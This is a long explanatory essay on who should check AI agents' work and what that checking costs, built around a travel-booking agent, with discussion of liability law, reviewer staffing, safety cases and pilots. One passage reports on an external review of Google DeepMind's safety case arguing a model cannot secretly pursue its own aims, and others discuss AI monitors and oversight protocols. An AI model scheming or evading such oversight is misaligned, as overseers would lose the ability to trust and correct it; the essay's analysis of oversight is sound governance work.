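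An average also hides how unevenly losses fall. An average loss of €150 could mean that all 80 customers lose €150, or that 79 lose nothing and one loses €12,000. The formula gives the same result for both, although most people can absorb a €150 loss and many can't absorb one of €12,000. Even when customers gain as a group, most save a few minutes each and a few bear the losses.

Rare failures that affect many customers at once are even harder to price, because the company's records probably won't contain one. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that a faulty update makes it move 2,000 bookings nobody asked it to touch. At €150 each, that failure would cost €300,000, or €15,000 a year on average, which reduces the yearly net gain to €1,380. But there is about an 86% chance that no such failure happens in three years, and a manager reviewing those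 years would then see a net gain every year.

In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini, who calls unchecked work "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". Shared software increases this kind of loss because one fault can reach many organisations. Pinter cites a study that found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals right after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A failure on that scale also changes the other terms in the formula. The travel company can repair one booking for €6, but it can't repair each booking at that price when 2,000 customers phone on the same morning and the clerks who used to answer have gone.

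## Deciding who should do each check

Once a company knows what a check costs and who bears that cost, it can ask who should do the check. Lawyers and economists have long asked who should prevent accidents. The best-known answer comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by Guido Calabresi, an American judge and law professor. He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent it at the lowest total cost. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls the book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for harm.

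The argument has four premises:

1. The aim is to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, counting the harm they do, the effort of preventing them and the expense of settling who pays.
2. Several parties could prevent a given mistake, and some could do it more cheaply than others.
3. A party that has to pay for a mistake will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.
4. The parties can't easily agree among themselves to pass the job to whoever does it best.

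If all four hold, making the cheapest cost avoider pay for the mistake will keep the total cost down.

The first premise doesn't require anyone to prevent every mistake. Calabresi points out that virtually all societies allow activities they value, even when those activities are certain to cause some accidents. The expense of settling who pays also matters. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted to replace arguments about fault with simpler rules of strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careless.

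The fourth premise matters because people who can bargain easily can correct a bad assignment of checks themselves. An airline and a travel company that share a booking system can pay each other to do certain checks. The travel company's 10,000 customers can't each negotiate like this, and Ben, who lost his seat because of his friend Anna's request, didn't know there was anything to negotiate.

### Three checks in a flight booking

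Anna can confirm the new date most easily because she already knows when she wants to fly, whereas the company could find out only by asking her.

The company, by contrast, is better placed to check the fare rules. Suppose a specialist there writes 300 test bookings covering every kind of ticket and spends ten minutes on each, or 50 hours in all. If 10,000 customers each spent ten minutes reading the rules instead, they would use almost 1,700 hours and understand the rules less well. The company could repeat the test 30 times a year, whenever the rules or the agent changed, and still use less time. It also has to decide what unclear rules mean, because customers can't.

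If the agent makes the same mistake for every company that uses it, it is usually cheapest for the developer to fix it. Suppose the agent tends to read "my flight" as everyone's flight. The developer could fix the fault for €40,000, while each company could build a workaround for €5,000. Workarounds for 50 companies would cost €250,000 in total, though for fewer than eight they would be cheaper than the fix. The companies still need to report the fault, because the developer can't fix it without knowing about it.

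A party can be responsible for a check without doing the check itself. The travel company could hire a contractor to test the fare rules, as long as the company still pays for any errors the tests miss.

### Objections to the principle

Nobody knows everyone's costs. The company knows what its clerks earn but may only guess how long customers take to read a summary, and it has a reason to guess low. It can also mistake a cheap check for an effective one. If a customer's glance costs €0.10 and catches one mistake in ten, while a clerk's check costs €1 and catches them all, the two cost the same per mistake caught, but the customer misses the other nine. To compare them, the company needs to measure how many mistakes each check catches, for example by running a test with planted errors.

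Preventing some mistakes also takes care from two parties. Suppose customers catch 90% of wrong dates when the summary is clear and they read it carefully, but only 20% otherwise. If the company pays for every missed date, customers have less reason to read carefully, and if customers pay, the company has less reason to improve the summary. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible for the summary and customers responsible for reading it. Many legal systems similarly reduce a careless victim's compensation. However, somebody then has to work out who did what, which could easily cost more than a €150 loss.

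A third difficulty is that a person's checking may be cheap only because she can't refuse to do it. If a supermarket can give an attendant a ninth self-checkout machine to watch without paying her more, she may be the cheapest person to watch it. Self-checkout staffing laws address this by capping the number of machines per attendant. Customers who must accept standard terms have little more say than the attendant does.

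Even an accurate calculation can give an unfair answer. The Ford electrician accused of stealing a cookie could perhaps have produced his bank statement faster than the catering company could search its payment records, but it still seems wrong to make him prove that he paid when the accuser has the evidence. Calabresi likewise treated justice as a separate requirement that could rule out an otherwise efficient system.

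### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an accident can take the blame for a system they had little control over. That person often looks like the cheapest cost avoider, because the action that would have prevented the accident was so small. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

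One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The standard remedy is to lower the nose, and American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to do it.

The aircraft's design made that harder. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where they monitored systems more than they flew. Neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose brought the readings back into range, so the correct action set off the alarm again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced this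 plane's.

Pushing a control stick forward costs nothing, so the pilots seem to be the cheapest cost avoiders if an assessor counts only that action. But they also needed regular practice at flying by hand and a warning they could understand. An assessor who includes the cost of keeping people ready may find that replacing a sensor is cheaper than relying on pilots to rescue the plane.

The same problem arose when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified her, and Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges.

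Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became widely known. Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied public blame more than legal liability, so her work can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable to society in the same way. Choosing which people to hold accountable is difficult because "human error" usually refers to the operator's mistakes and rarely to the designer's.

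An office can put a clerk in the same position. Suppose the travel company has her approve 800 of the agent's changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 36 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, she has time to check 160. Her approval of the other 640 mostly gives the company someone to blame. The company should either cut her workload or record those changes as unchecked and accept responsibility for them.

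### Sharing the work between developers and deployers

Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents. They argue that users shouldn't have to supervise systems that weren't designed to be supervised, and they make three recommendations to developers and three to deployers. The last column gives examples of how these recommendations might work at the travel company.

| For | Recommendation | In the booking example |
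|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it | Clicking on the £80 charge shows two fares of £40 |
| Developer | Provide controls for limiting the agent, and explain how to use them | The company can block changes to group bookings |
| Developer | Show what matters for the task and the person, instead of everything | Anna sees names and charges; a fare specialist can open the full log |
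| Deployer | Secure access to records and independent review, and define incidents in advance | The contract counts moving a traveller without consent as an incident |
| Deployer | Give overseers time, training and authority | The clerk has fewer approvals and can stop the agent |
| Deployer | Organise oversight at several levels | Clerks check changes, a team looks for patterns and managers commission audits |

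These recommendations fit the cheapest cost avoider principle fairly well, because each gives a party a task that only it can do, or that it can do once for everybody. They don't settle who bears the loss when a mistake still gets through, and none of them gives people outside the organisation a way to complain.

### The case for making users responsible

Many users want to decide what an agent may do. A programmer who turns off permission prompts on a test project may know that she would lose ten minutes if the agent made a mistake. If the agent's developer had to pay for every such mistake, it would probably restrict the agent or raise its price, even for careful users. There is also a moral argument that a person who chooses the goal, grants the access and enjoys the benefit should answer for the result. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance at the launch of its ChatGPT agent that "you're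 always in control".

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users legally responsible for overseeing their agents. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including its purchases. They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing its actions. They must also monitor their accounts for errors.

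Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all the agent's actions, but set a stricter standard for checking. Under these terms, users shouldn't rely on any output or action "without independently confirming" its accuracy, however small the stakes. Someone who followed that literally would lose much of the time the agent saved. OpenAI's wording is more realistic, but users must decide how much oversight is appropriate, and they may learn they guessed wrong only after a loss.

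Anthropic's terms also cap its liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 if the agent bought a useless $900 ticket. The Loyal Agents project compared the terms of four consumer AI products, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that all of them left much of the risk with users and that paying for a subscription made little difference. The project proposes terms in which providers accept defined duties, such as loyalty and care.

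The argument for user responsibility is convincing when the user can see what the agent is doing and restrict it. It doesn't justify leaving the travel company's losses with Anna. The company chose the agent and gave it access to the bookings, while she asked for a change much as she would have asked a clerk. If whoever delegates should answer for the result, the company should answer for most of this one. OpenAI's business terms similarly make the customer, here the travel company, "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable.

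### How the law divides the checking

The EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers separate duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for deployers to apply, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, though people who know about this bias can still give in to it.

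The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a minimum detection rate. The clerk with 36 seconds could argue that she lacked "support", but the deployer is free to organise its own resources.

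Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to help companies comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

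Many agents will fall outside these rules even then. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, and changing a flight doesn't obviously fall under any of them. Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes has no duties under Article 26 either, because the Act's definition of a deployer, which VDE quotes, excludes such use.

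The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers more kinds of AI, since it counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, and can't avoid this through its terms of service. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. This puts the cost of a faulty design on the party best placed to correct it. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so a user couldn't claim under it for a missed flight.

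A Canadian case is closer to Anna's. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. According to its answer, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that the airline hadn't explained "why customers should have to double-check information" from one page against another. This result is also efficient, because Air Canada could correct its chatbot once, while every customer would have had to cross-check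 it.

Moffatt received C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, about 15 months after the flights. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision. Air Canada also relied on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't show whether a carefully written clause could have made the customer responsible for checking.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does more to protect the person in the driving seat. When an authorised car is driving itself, that person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding. The company behind the driving system answers to the regulator instead. The person must still take over if the car gives enough warning that they need to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government has said it aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

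A car can qualify as self-driving only if it is safe without someone monitoring it and ready to step in, so a company can't call a car self-driving while relying on the person inside to catch its mistakes. Drivers who use ordinary assistance features remain responsible, however much of the driving the car does. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a developer that encourages users not to monitor an agent would be responsible for what it does while they aren't monitoring it.

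### What is left to bystanders

Ben signed no contract with the travel company's developer and didn't ask for his flight to change. Each arrangement gives a bystander something different:

| Arrangement | What a bystander gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, and sometimes an explanation | Ben's flight, unless booking counts as high-risk |
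| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury or damaged property, with no contract needed | Ben's new ticket and lost shift |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Little, because the case turned on a customer who relied on bad advice | Ben, who received no advice |
| UK rules on self-driving cars | Compensation from the car's insurer after an accident | A fire crew that loses ten minutes moving a stopped car |
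| Terms of service | No new rights | Any way to complain |

Terms of service can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them, but they can change who eventually pays. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its costs, where the law allows, if a third party brings a claim over their use of the service. If Anna had used a personal agent on those terms and Ben had sued Anthropic, she might have had to cover the company's costs. Ben may have other claims, perhaps under contract or data protection law, but he would have to work out whom to pursue over a loss of a few hundred pounds.

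Under a British act from 2018, the insurer pays the person injured by a self-driving car first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the injured person doesn't have to work out who that was. The travel company could do the same for Ben by buying him a new ticket as soon as he shows that his seat was moved without his consent, and then settling the bill with the developer. The company can also prevent the mistake, which Ben can't do because he finds out only when he tries to check in. Its software could hold any change to a group booking until every traveller agrees.

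## Deciding to deploy, limit or withdraw an agent

Once the travel company knows what the agent's mistakes cost and who should catch them, it can deploy the agent as it stands, restrict it to some tasks, pay people to do more of the checking, or withdraw it. It can choose differently for different tasks. Most of the losses in the earlier figures came from bookings with several travellers, so the company could let the agent change bookings for one traveller on its own and pay a clerk to check the group bookings.

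| Outcome | Evidence it needs | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The gain stays positive after counting the time of customers, colleagues and bystanders, and the total doesn't hide a serious loss to a few people | Heads of bookings and customer care |
| Restrict | Most of the harm comes from tasks that software can block, and a test shows that the block works | The same two, plus the engineer responsible for the block |
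| Fund the checking | Paid checkers catch enough planted errors to justify their wages | The same two, plus the finance director and the head of the checking team |
| Withdraw | No affordable combination passes, or a pilot meets its stopping rule | Any one of them |

The head of bookings and the head of customer care should approve the agent jointly, because the first gains from the savings and the second hears from the people who lose out. One signature is enough to stop it, because a needless pause costs some overtime, whereas a week of wrong changes can strand people. This rule wouldn't suit every agent, since a driverless car that pauses in traffic is a hazard.

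OpenAI has proposed something similar for training its most advanced models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers could each veto a training run, and the managers in charge of it would answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

Approval can also come with conditions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo decides whether to release new driving software. Specialists report on twelve criteria, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also sets how many miles the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how quickly the software reaches the whole fleet. The travel company could similarly approve its agent for 500 changes a day, on single bookings only, with refunds of up to €200.

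### How many reviewers the agent needs

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and refers 3% of them to a person. Reviewing those 300 cases at eight minutes each takes 40 hours. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift may have six productive hours after breaks, meetings and training, so the company needs seven reviewers a day.

The company needs seven reviewers on duty each day, so it has to employ twelve if the agent runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days. It also needs people to check some of the 9,700 actions that the agent didn't refer, to estimate how many were wrong. Auditing 100 of them a day at eight minutes each takes another 13 hours a day, which is work for more than two reviewers.

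Even if they review only the referred cases, seven people have 42 productive hours a day for 40 hours of work, so a run of difficult cases soon creates a queue. The table below assumes that 50 cases an hour arrive at random over a six-hour working day, that review times vary randomly around eight minutes, and that unfinished cases carry over to the next day. The last column adds a storm that closes an airport and triples referrals for two hours.

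| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait, normal days | Time to clear the storm backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 21 minutes | 13 working days |
| 8 | 83% | 3 minutes | 3 working days |
| 9 | 74% | 1 minute | 1½ working days |
| 10 | 67% | Under 30 seconds | 1 working day |

With seven reviewers, the storm leaves 195 cases waiting. The team can handle only two or three more cases an hour than normally arrive, so the backlog lasts for weeks. One such storm a month would raise the average number of referrals by about 2%, so a manager who staffs for the average would hardly notice it. The harm from a delay also tends to grow faster than the delay itself, because a customer who waits four hours instead of three minutes may miss the flight as well as lose the time.

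Long cases lengthen the queue even if the average stays the same. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output, the average wait is:

u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here u is the share of time the team is busy, s is the average time per case, and c² is the variance of those times divided by s². If every case takes exactly eight minutes, c² is zero. If nine in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 44, because someone has to correct a missed error, the average is still eight minutes but c² is 2.25, which makes the wait more than three times as long.

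Bartolucci and Vivo also find that busy reviewers have good reason to check less. Every minute spent on one case delays all the others, so the best response to a long queue is to let through more of the cases that look low-risk. Checking is therefore weakest when the agent refers the most cases. This result comes from a model of reviewers who weigh these tradeoffs rationally, and tired people may check even less.

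The six productive hours are also a guess. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes setting each reviewer's limit from records instead. The company would plot missed errors against daily workload for each type of case, and keep the workload below the point where missed errors start to rise.

Waymo had a surge like this in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for remote confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company had set the confirmation rules during its early deployment and was adjusting them for a much larger fleet.

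More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, emergency crews moved at least two of them, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Self-driving car expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a software failure. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't judge whether more staff would have been enough.

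In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. Before the travel company approves the agent, it could hold a drill by sending its reviewers two hours of storm referrals on an ordinary afternoon.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can look at it while it is still reversible. That is sensible for most flight changes, although a customer may lose the last seat while waiting. In San Francisco, a car that stopped to wait for an answer was already blocking the road, so refusing to act didn't help. The company should choose the default separately for each type of action, and count the people a refusal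 would hurt.

### When a safety case relies on a person

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument depends on a human catching errors, the company should have test results for that human, as it would for a brake or a smoke alarm. "Trained staff review high-risk changes" is not enough. A usable version for the travel company might read:

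- The duty reviewer, whose name is on the rota, checks every change to a group booking before it takes effect.
- In March, reviewers working at normal speed caught 46 of 50 planted errors.
- A check takes three minutes on average, and nobody does more than 100 a day.
- The booking software holds each change until the reviewer approves it, and she can switch the agent off without asking a manager.

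The detection rate in the second point is 92%, but it is based on only 50 errors. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 81%, and a cautious case would use that figure. The workload totals five hours a day, which fits into six productive hours. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds that reviewers need access to the original evidence and protection within the organisation. A reviewer who expects trouble for holding up a big client's booking doesn't really have the power to stop it.

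Reviewers' detection rate applies only to the cases they see. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are wrong, and the agent refers 300 actions for review, including 120 of the wrong ones. If reviewers catch 80% of those 120, they stop 96 errors, or 48% of the total. A safety case that gave only the 80% figure would greatly overstate the protection.

Expertise doesn't remove the need for a test. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper also describes draft European Commission guidelines under which a high-risk system stays in the AI Act's high-risk class if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output.

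In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise is that ordinary oversight already stops human employees from doing the same. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found that it didn't adequately specify this oversight. They add that an AI system may produce more than people can realistically review. They also couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise.

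These reviewers deliberately looked for reasons to think the system unsafe. They worked mainly from public documents, so Google DeepMind may have better unpublished evidence. They also praise the case for setting out its argument more openly than most.

### Whether published procedures count outsiders' work

Waymo's release procedure comes closest to counting the costs to people outside the company. One of its twelve criteria, "Impeded Progress", sets target rates for delays to other vehicles and for cars that staff have to recover from the road. No criterion mentions the time that police or firefighters spend on a stopped car, though Favarò and colleagues mention separate reviews of operations and incident handling that might cover some of it. They don't publish the targets. At the city's hearing on the blackout, Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its vehicles.

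OpenAI's procedures deal with much larger dangers than a hotel clerk's lost afternoon. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers training runs. Leaving out smaller harms is reasonable, but it means a deployer can't treat approval under these procedures as evidence about everyday checking.

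MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announces guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Under this guidance, FutureCIO explains, organisations should limit what agents can do and define points at which a person must approve an action. US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB). For AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, they must assess its impact before and throughout deployment and offer affected people remedies or appeals, according to National Law Review.

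An appeal would help Ben more than anything in the other documents, but appealing also takes work, and neither standard appears to call for a record of how long it takes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written for the Australian government on agents that deal with other organisations. It concentrates on what happens between agents, so the hotel employee who has to read the agent's message is mostly outside its scope.

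These are only a few prominent documents, and some companies may well count users' and bystanders' error-checking privately. A deployer that wants this count will probably have to add it to the standard it follows.

### Designing a pilot

The travel company can randomly assign each incoming request to the agent or a clerk, and have auditors check the results without knowing which of them handled each request. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 2% from one of 1%, it needs to audit about 2,300 changes in each group. At three minutes per change, auditing both groups takes about 230 hours.

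The two groups need separate clerks. If the agent passes its difficult cases to clerks in the comparison group, that group's customers will wait longer and the agent will look better than it is. Staffing in the agent's group, including any reviewers the developer supplies, should match what the company intends to pay for after the pilot. The pilot should also include a busy period, such as a school holiday.

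People outside the company need a phone line where they can report problems without an account. The company should also phone a random sample of the hotels and fellow travellers involved in both groups.

The company should write the stopping rule before the first booking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, it expects 0.8% of changes to contain an error that the customer misses. At about 2%, those errors would cancel the gain. The company could decide to stop if auditors find 15 or more in the first 1,000 changes. It would then have about a 2% chance of stopping through bad luck if the true rate is 0.8%, and about a 90% chance of stopping if the rate is 2%. A separate rule should cover serious single events, such as a child left without a seat.

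Without a stopping rule, a manager who has spent six months on the project can explain away each bad week. A manager who checks every Friday and declares success at the first good result can also stop too early, because luck alone will eventually produce a good week. The pilot should therefore run for a length set in advance unless it meets the stopping rule first. Waymo likewise sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation.

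### What to track after release

| Measure | How it can mislead | Possible trigger for action |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for help | If 90 customers wait one minute and ten wait 50, the average is under six minutes | More than one customer in 20 waits 15 minutes |
| Repair time | The clock may stop when staff close the case, though the customer still has no seat | One repair in ten takes over a day |
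| Abandoned cases | People who give up make the queue look shorter | Rate exceeds the clerks' rate in the pilot |
| Complaints from non-users | None may mean that nobody found the phone line | One traveller moved without consent |
| Planted errors caught | Last year's result may overstate what tired reviewers catch now | Below 80% |
| Oldest unreviewed case | Reviewers may take the easy cases first | Over one hour |

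These triggers are examples, and the right values depend on the pilot's results. Each trigger needs a named manager who can act on the day it is met. Reid and colleagues recommend pausing the agents or adding reviewers when reviewers have more work than they can handle. At Waymo, the field safety team can have all or part of the service suspended.

The company should look at the measures together. If waiting times fall in the same month that abandoned cases rise, customers may be hanging up.

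### How the decision goes wrong

Pilot projects often get the best staff, and plenty of them. If 12 reviewers handle 300 referrals a day during the pilot and only seven do afterwards, each reviewer's daily load rises from 25 cases to about 43, and the pilot's detection rate no longer applies. The developer's engineers may also fix problems overnight during a pilot, which they won't do for an ordinary customer.

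Managers can mistake silence for approval. A booking system might let a change through if no reviewer objects within ten minutes, so more changes go through unchecked as the queue grows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so letting a timer expire doesn't count. OpenAI's training guidelines are safer because they call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Silence from the public isn't good evidence of approval either, because people like Ben may not know that an agent was involved.

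A third failure is budgeting for the savings before the pilot ends. The finance department may remove the clerks' wages from the budget from January because the agent is forecast to replace them, even though the pilot runs until June. By then nobody is left to check the agent's work or take it back if the agent fails. Dollar General could reverse its self-checkout policy partly because its shops still had plenty of employees who knew how to run a till. The travel company should count the savings only after it has paid for the checking, and should keep enough trained clerks to be able to withdraw the agent.

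Even if checking is adequate at first, growth can reduce it. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if the work keeps growing and the reviewers' capacity doesn't, the share they can review must fall towards zero. If a company's agent doubles its actions every year and its review capacity stays the same, the share it refers to reviewers can fall from 3% in the first year to 1.5% in the second and 0.75% in the third. This can happen without anyone deciding to check less, because somebody adjusts the referral threshold to fit the staff available.

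### Three objections

Agents are improving, so a company might reasonably expect the burden of checking their work to shrink before it finishes hiring reviewers. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke rules much less often than older ones, and false security reports to curl had almost stopped by late 2026. Waymo expects its cars to need fewer confirmations in a blackout now that they receive information about the outage.

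But people also use better agents more. An agent that gets 1% of 40,000 actions wrong makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 2% of 10,000 wrong. Curl's maintainers, for example, ended up with more work after the reports improved. The company can review the staffing every quarter and reduce it when measured errors fall, but it shouldn't reduce it just because errors are forecast to fall.

The second objection is that AI can do the checking. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that works with a human to evaluate bids for contracts. The pair gave inconsistent results in 2.8% of cases, below the 5% limit set in advance, and did no worse than two human reviewers. That supports replacing one of two human reviewers with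 AI, but consistent reviewers can still agree on the wrong bid.

AI checking costs money too, though probably less than people would. According to SmarterX, OpenAI's expanded monitoring will use roughly 20% of the computing power of the models it watches. False alarms may cost more. If an automatic reviewer catches 89% of the 200 errors in 10,000 actions but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 correct ones, it raises 374 alerts. At eight minutes each, a person needs 50 hours to check them, more than the 40 hours of referrals the reviewer was supposed to reduce. But the reviewer finds 178 errors, compared with 120 in the agent's own referrals, so the extra ten hours may be worth it.

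Bartolucci and Vivo give a general test for whether AI relieves an overloaded team. Reviewing and later correcting the AI's work must take people less time than doing the work themselves, and the AI must handle a large enough share of the cases. An AI checker should pass the same planted-error test as a human checker, preferably one that includes real mistakes from the company's own records, because a checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. Someone still has to be responsible for the errors it misses and fix them.

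The third objection, that all this counting will block useful systems, has some force. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one safety case. If an agent would leave the company and its customers €30,000 a month better off, three months of extra assessment costs them €90,000 in lost benefit, plus the assessors' pay. Companies also rarely examine their human staff this closely, so an agent may have to meet a standard that the clerks never had to meet.

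The comparison group partly answers the last point, because the pilot also measures the clerks' mistakes and the work those mistakes cause. Restricting the tasks or funding some of the checking also lets a company start using an agent that would fail as a whole, and customers get some of the benefit while the pilot runs. The effort put into the assessment should depend on what the agent can change. An agent that drafts internal notes may need only an afternoon's assessment, while one that moves people's flights needs the full pilot. The figures need only be precise enough to settle the decision. If hotels spend between 120 and 250 hours a month on the agent's messages, and the agent would still be worth having at 400 hours, the company can stop phoning hotels to refine the estimate.
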